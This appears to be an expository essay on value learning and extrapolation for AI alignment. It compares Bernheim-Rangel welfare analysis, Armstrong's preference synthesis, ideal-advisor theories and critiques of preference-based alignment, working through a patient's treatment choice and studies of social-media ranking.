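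This argument is good when an AI has to select a treatment for Ana. It is weaker when her own choices rest on habits she has never examined, because she may not have weighed anything. Bernheim addresses this with the example of Norman, who never orders salad. An economist might claim that Norman really prefers salad but always follows habit. Bernheim would reject that claim if no setting would lead Norman to choose salad. This test helps keep an AI from inventing hidden preferences, but its result depends heavily on the range of settings that can be imagined.

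Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the wider practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences behind them. They doubt that each person has an inner rational agent to uncover. Thoma (2020) defends Bernheim and Rangel's framework against Sugden's criticism. The framework's rule allows inconsistency, so it does not require an inner agent with a complete ranking.

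Bernheim's definition of a mistake, read strictly, covers only people who misuse information they already have. If nobody has told Ana that surgery works nine times in ten, her refusal is not a mistake by this definition, and an AI that knows far more than she does would have little to correct. His broader principle, that people are the best judges of their own good when correctly informed, suits extrapolation better. But when the AI cannot inform Ana, it must predict what she would choose if she were informed.

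### Using preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people value. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong explains his proposed way round this result, which is to look for people's preferences in their mental pictures of outcomes. A baby turtle crawls towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. If it crawls towards a street lamp, it does not prefer lamps, because, unlike people, it has no mental picture of outcomes.

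Armstrong starts with what he calls partial preferences. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema imagines going with a friend and going alone, and judges that going with the friend would be better. This small mental model leaves out almost everything else in the world. An AI following Armstrong's plan would collect many such judgements and combine them into one utility function. It would use both the person's choices and their statements as evidence about the judgements, though either could be misleading.

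Partial preferences often conflict, so the AI needs rules for combining them. By default, it adds up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. It combines preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, so that none of them is sacrificed too much. Multiplying scores is a simple way to do this. Two identity preferences satisfied at 0.5 each have a product of 0.25, while two satisfied at 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of only 0.09, although both pairs add up to 1.

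A person's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences) can override these defaults, which is useful when Bernheim's test doesn't settle the conflict. Suppose Ana knows the odds, but her dread of the operation lowers its value to her by 40 points. If she thinks her fear deserves respect, she should stay on medication. If she wishes fear had less control over her life, the AI should give it less weight. Surgery becomes the better treatment once the dread counts for less than 30 points, or three quarters of its present strength.

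But the rule does not specify how much weight a disapproved fear should keep, and reasonable versions of the synthesis could set it above or below three quarters. Armstrong accepts that any method involves many such choices. He wants an adequate result rather than an ideal one, and says the whole approach has gone wrong if small changes to the method could lead to disaster. The uncertainty about Ana is tolerable by this standard, since neither treatment would be a disaster for her.

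The authority that Armstrong gives to meta-preferences is harder to justify. He describes how people invent a justification in company for what they already wanted to do, and later adopt it as part of their morality. His example of a hypocrite is a preacher who condemns homosexuality and sleeps with men. If the preacher sincerely wishes that he did not desire men, this meta-preference counts against the desire. Many people would say that the wish needs correcting instead. An AI could discard the wish if it depended on a false belief, such as that the desire is a disease, but otherwise the AI would have to treat it as part of what the preacher values.

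Armstrong also wants to keep the result close to the person's starting values. He is wary of methods that let a person revise their values until they approve of them all, because these only guarantee that the person will endorse the values they end up with. Through small steps, each acceptable to them at the time, someone could reach values they would have found appalling at the outset. But he does not let the person veto the result based on their starting values, since some of their starting preferences will depend on falsehoods.

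### Asking the informed self

Philosophers from Henry Sidgwick onwards have suggested that what is good for a person is what they would want with full information. A well-known difficulty is that a fully informed person has no use for more information. Ana may need to look up when the clinic opens, but a fully informed Ana would not want to. Later versions therefore ask what the informed self would advise the actual one to do. Norlin (1995), a review of Connie Rosati's work, calls this adviser the person's "Ideal Advisor". Yudkowsky's CEV is similar, though he offers it as a method for an AI to follow, not a definition of what is good.

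Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. The adviser has to compare all the lives a person could lead, and some lives can be judged only by living them. But living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Someone who had spent decades as a worldly art critic could not then find out what it is like to live simply and know nothing else. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but suddenly remembering a simple life is different from living one, and the adviser would judge it from a perspective that the person living it never had. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying worry that the limitations the theory removes help shape how we value things.

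Sobel also objects that a person's informed selves at 20 and at 70 may give different advice, and it is unclear which to follow. Another objection is that an adviser who has experienced perfection might find the actual person's life so pitiful that it would think the person better off dead, as people sometimes think about themselves after a serious brain injury. Yudkowsky replied to this last objection with his proposal for gains and losses. If the adviser valued outcomes instead of comparing them with its own condition, an ordinary life would not look like a terrible loss, and improvements to it would still look like gains.

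Gwern replies that Sobel's arguments require an adviser never to err, which no method of judging lives could achieve. He also thinks that people who fear the adviser would go mad are treating a very capable system too much like a human being. This reply defends an AI better than it defends a philosophical theory, because an AI can act on a judgement that is only approximately right, while a definition of what is good for Ana fails if it is ever wrong about what is good for her. Nick Bostrom proposed a parliament for weighing rival moral theories, and some writers on CEV suggest adapting it so that many informed versions of a person vote and bargain. This too would help an AI decide what to do when the versions disagree, but it does not show that the result is correct.

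Rosati (1995) doubts that such an adviser makes sense and that people would have reason to listen to it. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* describes the ideal behind the theory as a bird's-eye view that takes in all the viewpoints a person would have in their different possible lives. According to Norlin, Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. After living thousands of lives, the adviser may care about very different things from Ana, who could fairly ask why the adviser's opinions should count as hers.

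Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, discusses Rosati's related argument that the theory cannot properly advise people about what kind of person to become, because it identifies them with their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu replies that ideals are part of a person's motives, so the adviser can start from them too. This makes the theory more like Armstrong's, and it raises the same question of how much an ideal should count against the desires that conflict with it.

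### Ana and the addict

The three rules give the same result when a false belief causes the conflict, but different results when fear or craving does. The table below applies them to Ana and to two people addicted to heroin, one who wants to stop and one who does not.

| Case | Respect choices unless mistaken | Use preferences about preferences | Ask the informed self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has the odds wrong | Surgery, if she would accept it knowing the odds | Surgery | Surgery |
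| Ana is content on medication | Medication | Medication | Probably medication |
| Ana dreads the operation | Medication | Depends on whether she endorses the dread | Depends on which informed self answers |
| The addict wants to stop | Ignore choices that cues have triggered | Discount the craving | Depends on which informed self answers |
| The addict does not want to stop | Respect heroin use if it continues away from cues | Give the desire its full weight | Depends on which informed self answers |

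If Ana dreads the operation, she has not misunderstood anything, so Bernheim's test gives no reason to overrule her. But her choices may still conflict if, for example, she agrees to surgery in the doctor's office and refuses it in the operating theatre, knowing the correct odds both times. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would then rank neither treatment above the other. Even if she knew everything about the operation, Ana might want to leave while on the trolley but advise surgery after recovering, when she might barely remember her dread.

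Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose that much drug use by addicts is a mistake triggered by things they associate with the drug, such as a familiar street corner. They think addictive drugs make the brain's dopamine system exaggerate the connection between these cues and rewards. They therefore disregard choices an addict makes in the presence of the cues and rely on choices made away from them, such as entering a clinic or taking another route home. They also argue that addicts often understand and manage their own weakness, so an observer can find such choices.

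The rule leaves room for drug use to be rational, and Bernheim and Rangel (2005) describe it in *From neuroscience to public policy* as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake. If an addict calmly plans to keep using heroin, far from any cue and with an accurate idea of the consequences, the rule protects the plan. Armstrong's method would too, as long as the addict did not want to be rid of the desire. Anyone who still thinks heroin is bad for this addict must appeal to something other than the addict's own judgement.

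Asking what an informed self would want does not easily resolve the conflict. Full information about heroin would include how addiction feels, and a self who knew that first-hand might want more heroin. Yudkowsky says that even if addiction would make him think heroin was wonderful, that is no reason to give him any. He wants the AI to model how his present values would judge a future experience, without adopting the desires it would produce. This works for people who have never used heroin, but an addict's present values already include the craving. The AI would still have to decide which of those values to use, and the best evidence is probably what the addict chooses away from drug cues and what they say about their craving.

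### What people click on and what they say they want

Online platforms face the same conflict. They mostly rank posts by the choices users are likely to make (clicking, sharing or replying), though users also have opinions about what they would like to see.

Smitha Milli and colleagues measured the difference on Twitter, now X, in a study published in 2025. For each of about 800 users, they collected posts that the platform's algorithm had selected and the latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then judged both sets without knowing which was which. The algorithm's political posts were more hostile:

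| Political posts | Selected by the algorithm | Latest from accounts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 62% | 52% |
| Hostile to the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political ones, which made them feel worse about the other side. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the posts shown were less angry and hostile. But this ranking might also show people fewer posts from those they disagree with.

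Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had earlier built a model of how clicks and wishes can diverge. In it, a reflective system and an impulsive one share control of a user. Here is a simplified version. Someone opens an app to read a message from a friend, which is worth 15. Every post, including the message, takes up time worth 2, and each further post is worth only 1. After each post, there is a chance $p$ that impulse keeps the person reading, so they read $p/(1-p)$ further posts on average:

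| Chance that impulse continues | Posts read | Total value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | $13 - 1 = 12$ |
| 0.9 | 10 | $13 - 9 = 4$ |
| 0.95 | 20 | $13 - 19 = -6$ |

A company that counts the posts people read will think it has improved the app at every step. When $p$ is 0.9, the user keeps opening the app because the message is still worth the lost time. At 0.95, a user who foresees what will happen will delete the app. Better posts would also keep people reading, so the company cannot tell from reading time alone whether it is serving its users or exploiting their impulses.

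Impulse is only one possible explanation of Milli's results. Users may falsely believe, based on a headline, that a post offers more than it does. Some may read angry posts because they think they ought to know what their opponents are saying, so they value the reading itself. Users may also claim to want calmer posts because it sounds better. In pilot surveys by Bernheim and James Andreoni, some people predicted how happy they would say they were after a bad event, and others predicted how happy they would feel. The first group predicted more happiness.

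The three rules would treat the clicks differently. An AI following Armstrong would give weight to a user's wish to be less absorbed by quarrels. An AI that consulted an informed self would have to determine whether that self had spent the year reading the angry feed or the calm one. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, neither clicks nor survey answers would be enough. Better evidence would be which feed people chose after using each for a month, when they knew how much time each had taken and how they had felt.

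## The view that neither kind of data captures human values

If people tried each feed for a month and then chose the calm one, an AI would learn what they preferred, but not whether the quarrels had bored them or whether they thought it wrong to enjoy other people's anger. A number for how much they valued each month would not show this either. Some critics conclude that choices and utilities both leave out much of human values, and that an AI should not aim to satisfy either.

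Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make this case at length. They call the view they oppose preferentism and describe it as four theses that researchers often hold together:

| Thesis | Main objection |
|---|---|
| People roughly maximise a utility function that represents their preferences | People make systematic errors, and a single utility function may not exist |
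| Rationality means maximising expected utility, and we should design and analyse AI systems accordingly | A rational agent can leave some options unranked, and expected utility theory gives no account of which preferences are worth having |
| Aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences | Preferences change, vary with the context and depend on other people |
| Aligning an AI with many people means satisfying their combined preferences | Nobody has a justified common scale for different people's preferences, and optimising for everyone at once is computationally intractable |

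Savage and Peterson disagree about whether to start from acts or outcomes, but both describe a person with one utility function, so the critique applies to both.

### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it records only a ranking. Thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty and health, both describe and evaluate a thing. They argue that people construct preferences from judgements that use thick concepts, and suggest modelling this in three stages. A person first evaluates the options in several separate ways, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and finally decides.

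The reasons matter for extrapolation because they affect what people want when circumstances change. Suppose Ana and another patient both value full recovery at 100 and life on medication at 60. Ana wants to recover so that she can go back to teaching, and the other patient because he hates depending on a drug. If Ana's school closes, she may value recovery less, but he would value it as much as before. An AI given only the two numbers would treat both patients alike.

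One reply is that reasons are just more evidence about utilities. The Bayesian model that combined Ana's choices, ratings and stated beliefs could also include a factor for the reasons she gives. If she says the anaesthetic frightens her, the AI should assign a higher probability to her being averse to the operation. Her wish to teach also fits de Font-Reaulx's formula, in which an outcome gets part of its value from the other outcomes it makes more likely.

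*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes connections that are harder to fit into such a formula. People may value their health in order to be there for their children, which the formula can represent. But they may also value family as part of a good life, and being part of a good life is different from making one more likely. People can also argue about their reasons. If one group wants free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits because harmful speech threatens people's dignity, each can respond to the other's reason, whereas their opposite rankings alone would look like a difference in taste.

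Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a more flexible utility function that takes thick concepts as its inputs, but they object that these inputs are hard to compute. For example, judging whether an act is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do. This is a good reason not to expect a short list of measurable features to be enough, but a utility function might still be able to use the concepts once an AI had learned them. The two sides may therefore want much the same data, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences are informative about the values behind them.

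### Values without a common scale

The objection that no single utility function exists is harder to answer with more data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have a preferential gap, meaning that they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. Such gaps can arise when values are incommensurable, which means that there is no common scale for weighing them.

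A small bonus can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. If staying and leaving were equally good, an extra £100 for staying should settle the matter, but many people would remain just as torn. No utility function can represent this, because if $u(\text{stay}) = u(\text{leave})$ and the person values the money, then $u(\text{stay with £100}) > u(\text{leave})$.

A defender of utilities could say that the person has an exact ranking but does not know what it is. The person's hesitation alone does not refute this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. They also accept that people often put their values on one scale for a limited purpose. Someone buying groceries can usually decide how much more to pay for better quality.

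Another defence is that gaps are irrational because they expose people to loss. Someone might swap staying with the £100 for leaving, since they prefer neither, and later swap leaving for staying without the £100. They would then have lost £100. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that such a person can follow a rule of never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up staying with the £100, they would refuse to stay without it. The rule prevents the loss, but it makes the person's choices depend on what they were offered earlier.

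### What an extrapolation could still conclude

We can represent a person whose preferences have gaps by a set of utility functions instead of one. The person prefers one option to another if every function in the set ranks it higher, and has no preference if the functions disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend related methods, such as giving each option a range of utilities or a separate score for each value.

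Suppose Ana cares about her health and about being near her family, and cannot say exactly how they compare. She does not mind operations. A specialist hospital in a distant city would operate with a 0.9 chance of success, but she would have to stay there for a long time afterwards. Her local hospital has a 0.8 chance. Her usual values of 100, 60 and 0 now measure only her health, so expected health after surgery is 100 times the chance of success. One utility function gives health a weight of 0.8 and family 0.2, and the other gives health 0.4 and family 0.6:

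| Treatment | Expected health | Family | Utility if health has weight 0.8 | Utility if health has weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 60 | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Local surgery | 80 | 70 | 78 | 74 |
| Distant surgery | 90 | 50 | 82 | 66 |

Ana wrongly believes that surgery works only half the time at either hospital. With that belief, local surgery is worth 54 or 62, depending on the utility function, and distant surgery is worth 50, so both functions rank medication above surgery and she refuses surgery. Once the AI corrects her belief, both functions rank local surgery above medication. They still differ on which hospital is better and on whether distant surgery is better than medication.

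The conclusion about local surgery also holds for every weight between the two. If $w$ is the weight on health, the advantage of local surgery over medication is

$$20w - 10(1-w) = 30w - 10$$

which is positive whenever $w$ is above one third. Distant surgery is better than local surgery only if $w$ is above two thirds. The extrapolation therefore shows that Ana should not stay on medication, but it does not show which hospital she should choose.

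An AI sometimes has to act anyway. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* lists what it could do when its objectives do not rank the options: do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. For Ana, asking is the obvious answer. Doing nothing would be a mistake, because it would leave her on medication. If nobody could reach her in time, the AI could pick either hospital without claiming that she prefers it. It needs a way to choose, but not necessarily a complete ranking of what she values.

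Eckersley also suggests giving each ranking a probability. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.8 is equally likely, local surgery is the best treatment with a probability of two thirds and distant surgery with a probability of one third. An AI could act when the leading option's probability exceeds the other's by a chosen margin, and otherwise ask. With a margin of 0.25 it would book local surgery, and with a margin of 0.5 it would ask Ana. Probabilities give the AI more guidance than a set does, but they are most naturally read as uncertainty about a correct weight, and a critic who believes in incommensurable values denies that a correct weight exists.

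Sets of utility functions also work less well for preferences that form a loop, like those of Arbital's diner, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A transitive ranking that kept the first two preferences would have to put onions above mushrooms, which contradicts the third. Eckersley proves that a transitive ranking must leave at least two comparisons in such a loop undecided to avoid contradicting any of them, so a set could keep only one of the diner's three preferences. Bernheim and Rangel's rule keeps two, because it does not require transitivity. Eckersley was mainly concerned with decisions about future populations, where philosophers have proved that several plausible principles cannot all be true.

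### Norms for an AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms that suit its social role, and they want the people it affects to negotiate those norms. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They do not want an AI to maximise a person's utilities, even if it can represent them better.

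On this view, a good assistant admits it is uncertain about what the person wants. When options are incomparable, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse requests to harm others. In Ana's case, it would explain what each hospital offers and leave the choice to her.

The data for this approach would be people's judgements about how an AI in a given role should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already collect much of it under another name. A rater who picks the more helpful or less harmful of two answers is usually applying a standard, not reporting a personal wish. Methods that train a model on written principles, including principles chosen by members of the public, come closer to the proposal. The 2024 paper is a research agenda and does not test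 whether these methods serve people better than methods that aim to satisfy preferences.

People may also fail to agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to, or letting groups run separate systems when these have little effect on anyone else. When a system could seriously harm outsiders, they can only hope that people will negotiate minimum safety standards. They reply, fairly, that agreeing on a few rules is probably easier than agreeing on how to weigh everybody's preferences.

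Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant guided by norms must still learn each user's preferences, although it learns separately how to act on them. The norms can also conflict. If Ana refuses treatment because of a false belief that she will not discuss, an assistant that should both respect her choices and protect her interests must put one first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows how to put a principle as abstract as coherent extrapolated volition into practice, and they propose a more limited goal instead.

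### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues propose replacing preferences with "thick models of value" for both institutions and AI systems. They also reject the common alternative of writing values as plain text. The instruction "be helpful" does not by itself determine whether a model should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

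A thick model restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. It might require that a value be part of living well and not just a means to something else. It might require that the value be connected to something people do, or that it still seem good when considered from several points of view. It might also require that a new value improve on an old one, for example by accounting for something the old one overlooked.

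The best-developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some people at first wanted the reply to forbid abortion on the Bible's authority. After reflection, they paid attention to things like whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. The method combines these judgements into a graph and uses it to find the values the group considers wisest.

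In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence that people will accept the method, but it does not show that the interviews identified the participants' values correctly, or that an AI guided by the graph would make choices they would later endorse. Edelman and colleagues also mention programs that learn norms from collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

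Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed how 94 papers in the field used the word "values". They found that 79 per cent did not define or describe values, 82 per cent used preferences as a substitute, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. But they found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential publications, all closely tied to training on human preferences, so high proportions are unsurprising. The reviewers agreed only about 53 per cent of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin. The review gives good reason to think that this part of the field rarely defends its assumptions, but it does not show that the assumptions are false.

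Smart and colleagues recommend learning from anthropology, which studies values in particular communities. They discuss one account by the anthropologist David Graeber, in which value is the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in a form their society recognises. Data of this kind would record what people do, what it means in their community, and whose values are being described. Smart and colleagues have not built or tested a system that uses such data.

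### Whether reflection finds values or makes them

A defender of utilities can accept reasons as evidence and use a set of utility functions where values have no common scale. The remaining dispute is whether anything more exact exists for reflection to find. Suppose that everything Ana has said and done fits any weight on health between 0.4 and 0.8. She thinks for a week, settles on 0.5 and chooses the local hospital. She may have had that weight all along, in which case better questions would have revealed it, or she may have had no exact weight until she decided.

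Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish becoming better informed from changing one's values. They accept that an AI might predict what people would want with more knowledge or more careful reasoning. But people's values can also drift, change with a new way of life, or be changed on purpose, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the AI has no reason to treat them as what the person wanted all along.

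If reflection reveals values, an AI could in principle work out Ana's weight and choose a hospital for her. If reflection creates values, the AI might correctly predict that she would settle on 0.5 after talking to her family and on 0.7 after talking to her surgeon. The first weight favours local surgery and the second favours distant surgery. An AI that acted on either prediction would be making a decision that Ana had not made.

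Researchers could ask similar patients to consider the same facts and arguments in different orders. If the order made little difference to their answers, that would support the view that they were discovering something, though shared social pressure could also make their answers similar. If the order made a large difference, they might be making new values, or some of them might have reflected badly. The interviews for the moral graph face the same problem. Edelman and colleagues believe such interviews reach the values behind people's slogans, but they also warn that in a long conversation with an AI it becomes hard to distinguish what people would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted.

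Their idea that one value can improve on another lies between the two views. A value can be new to Ana and still correct an omission she recognises in her old one. An AI could then rule out changes she would not see as improvements, even if several results remained acceptable. If some of those results favoured the local hospital and others the distant one, the AI would still have to ask her.
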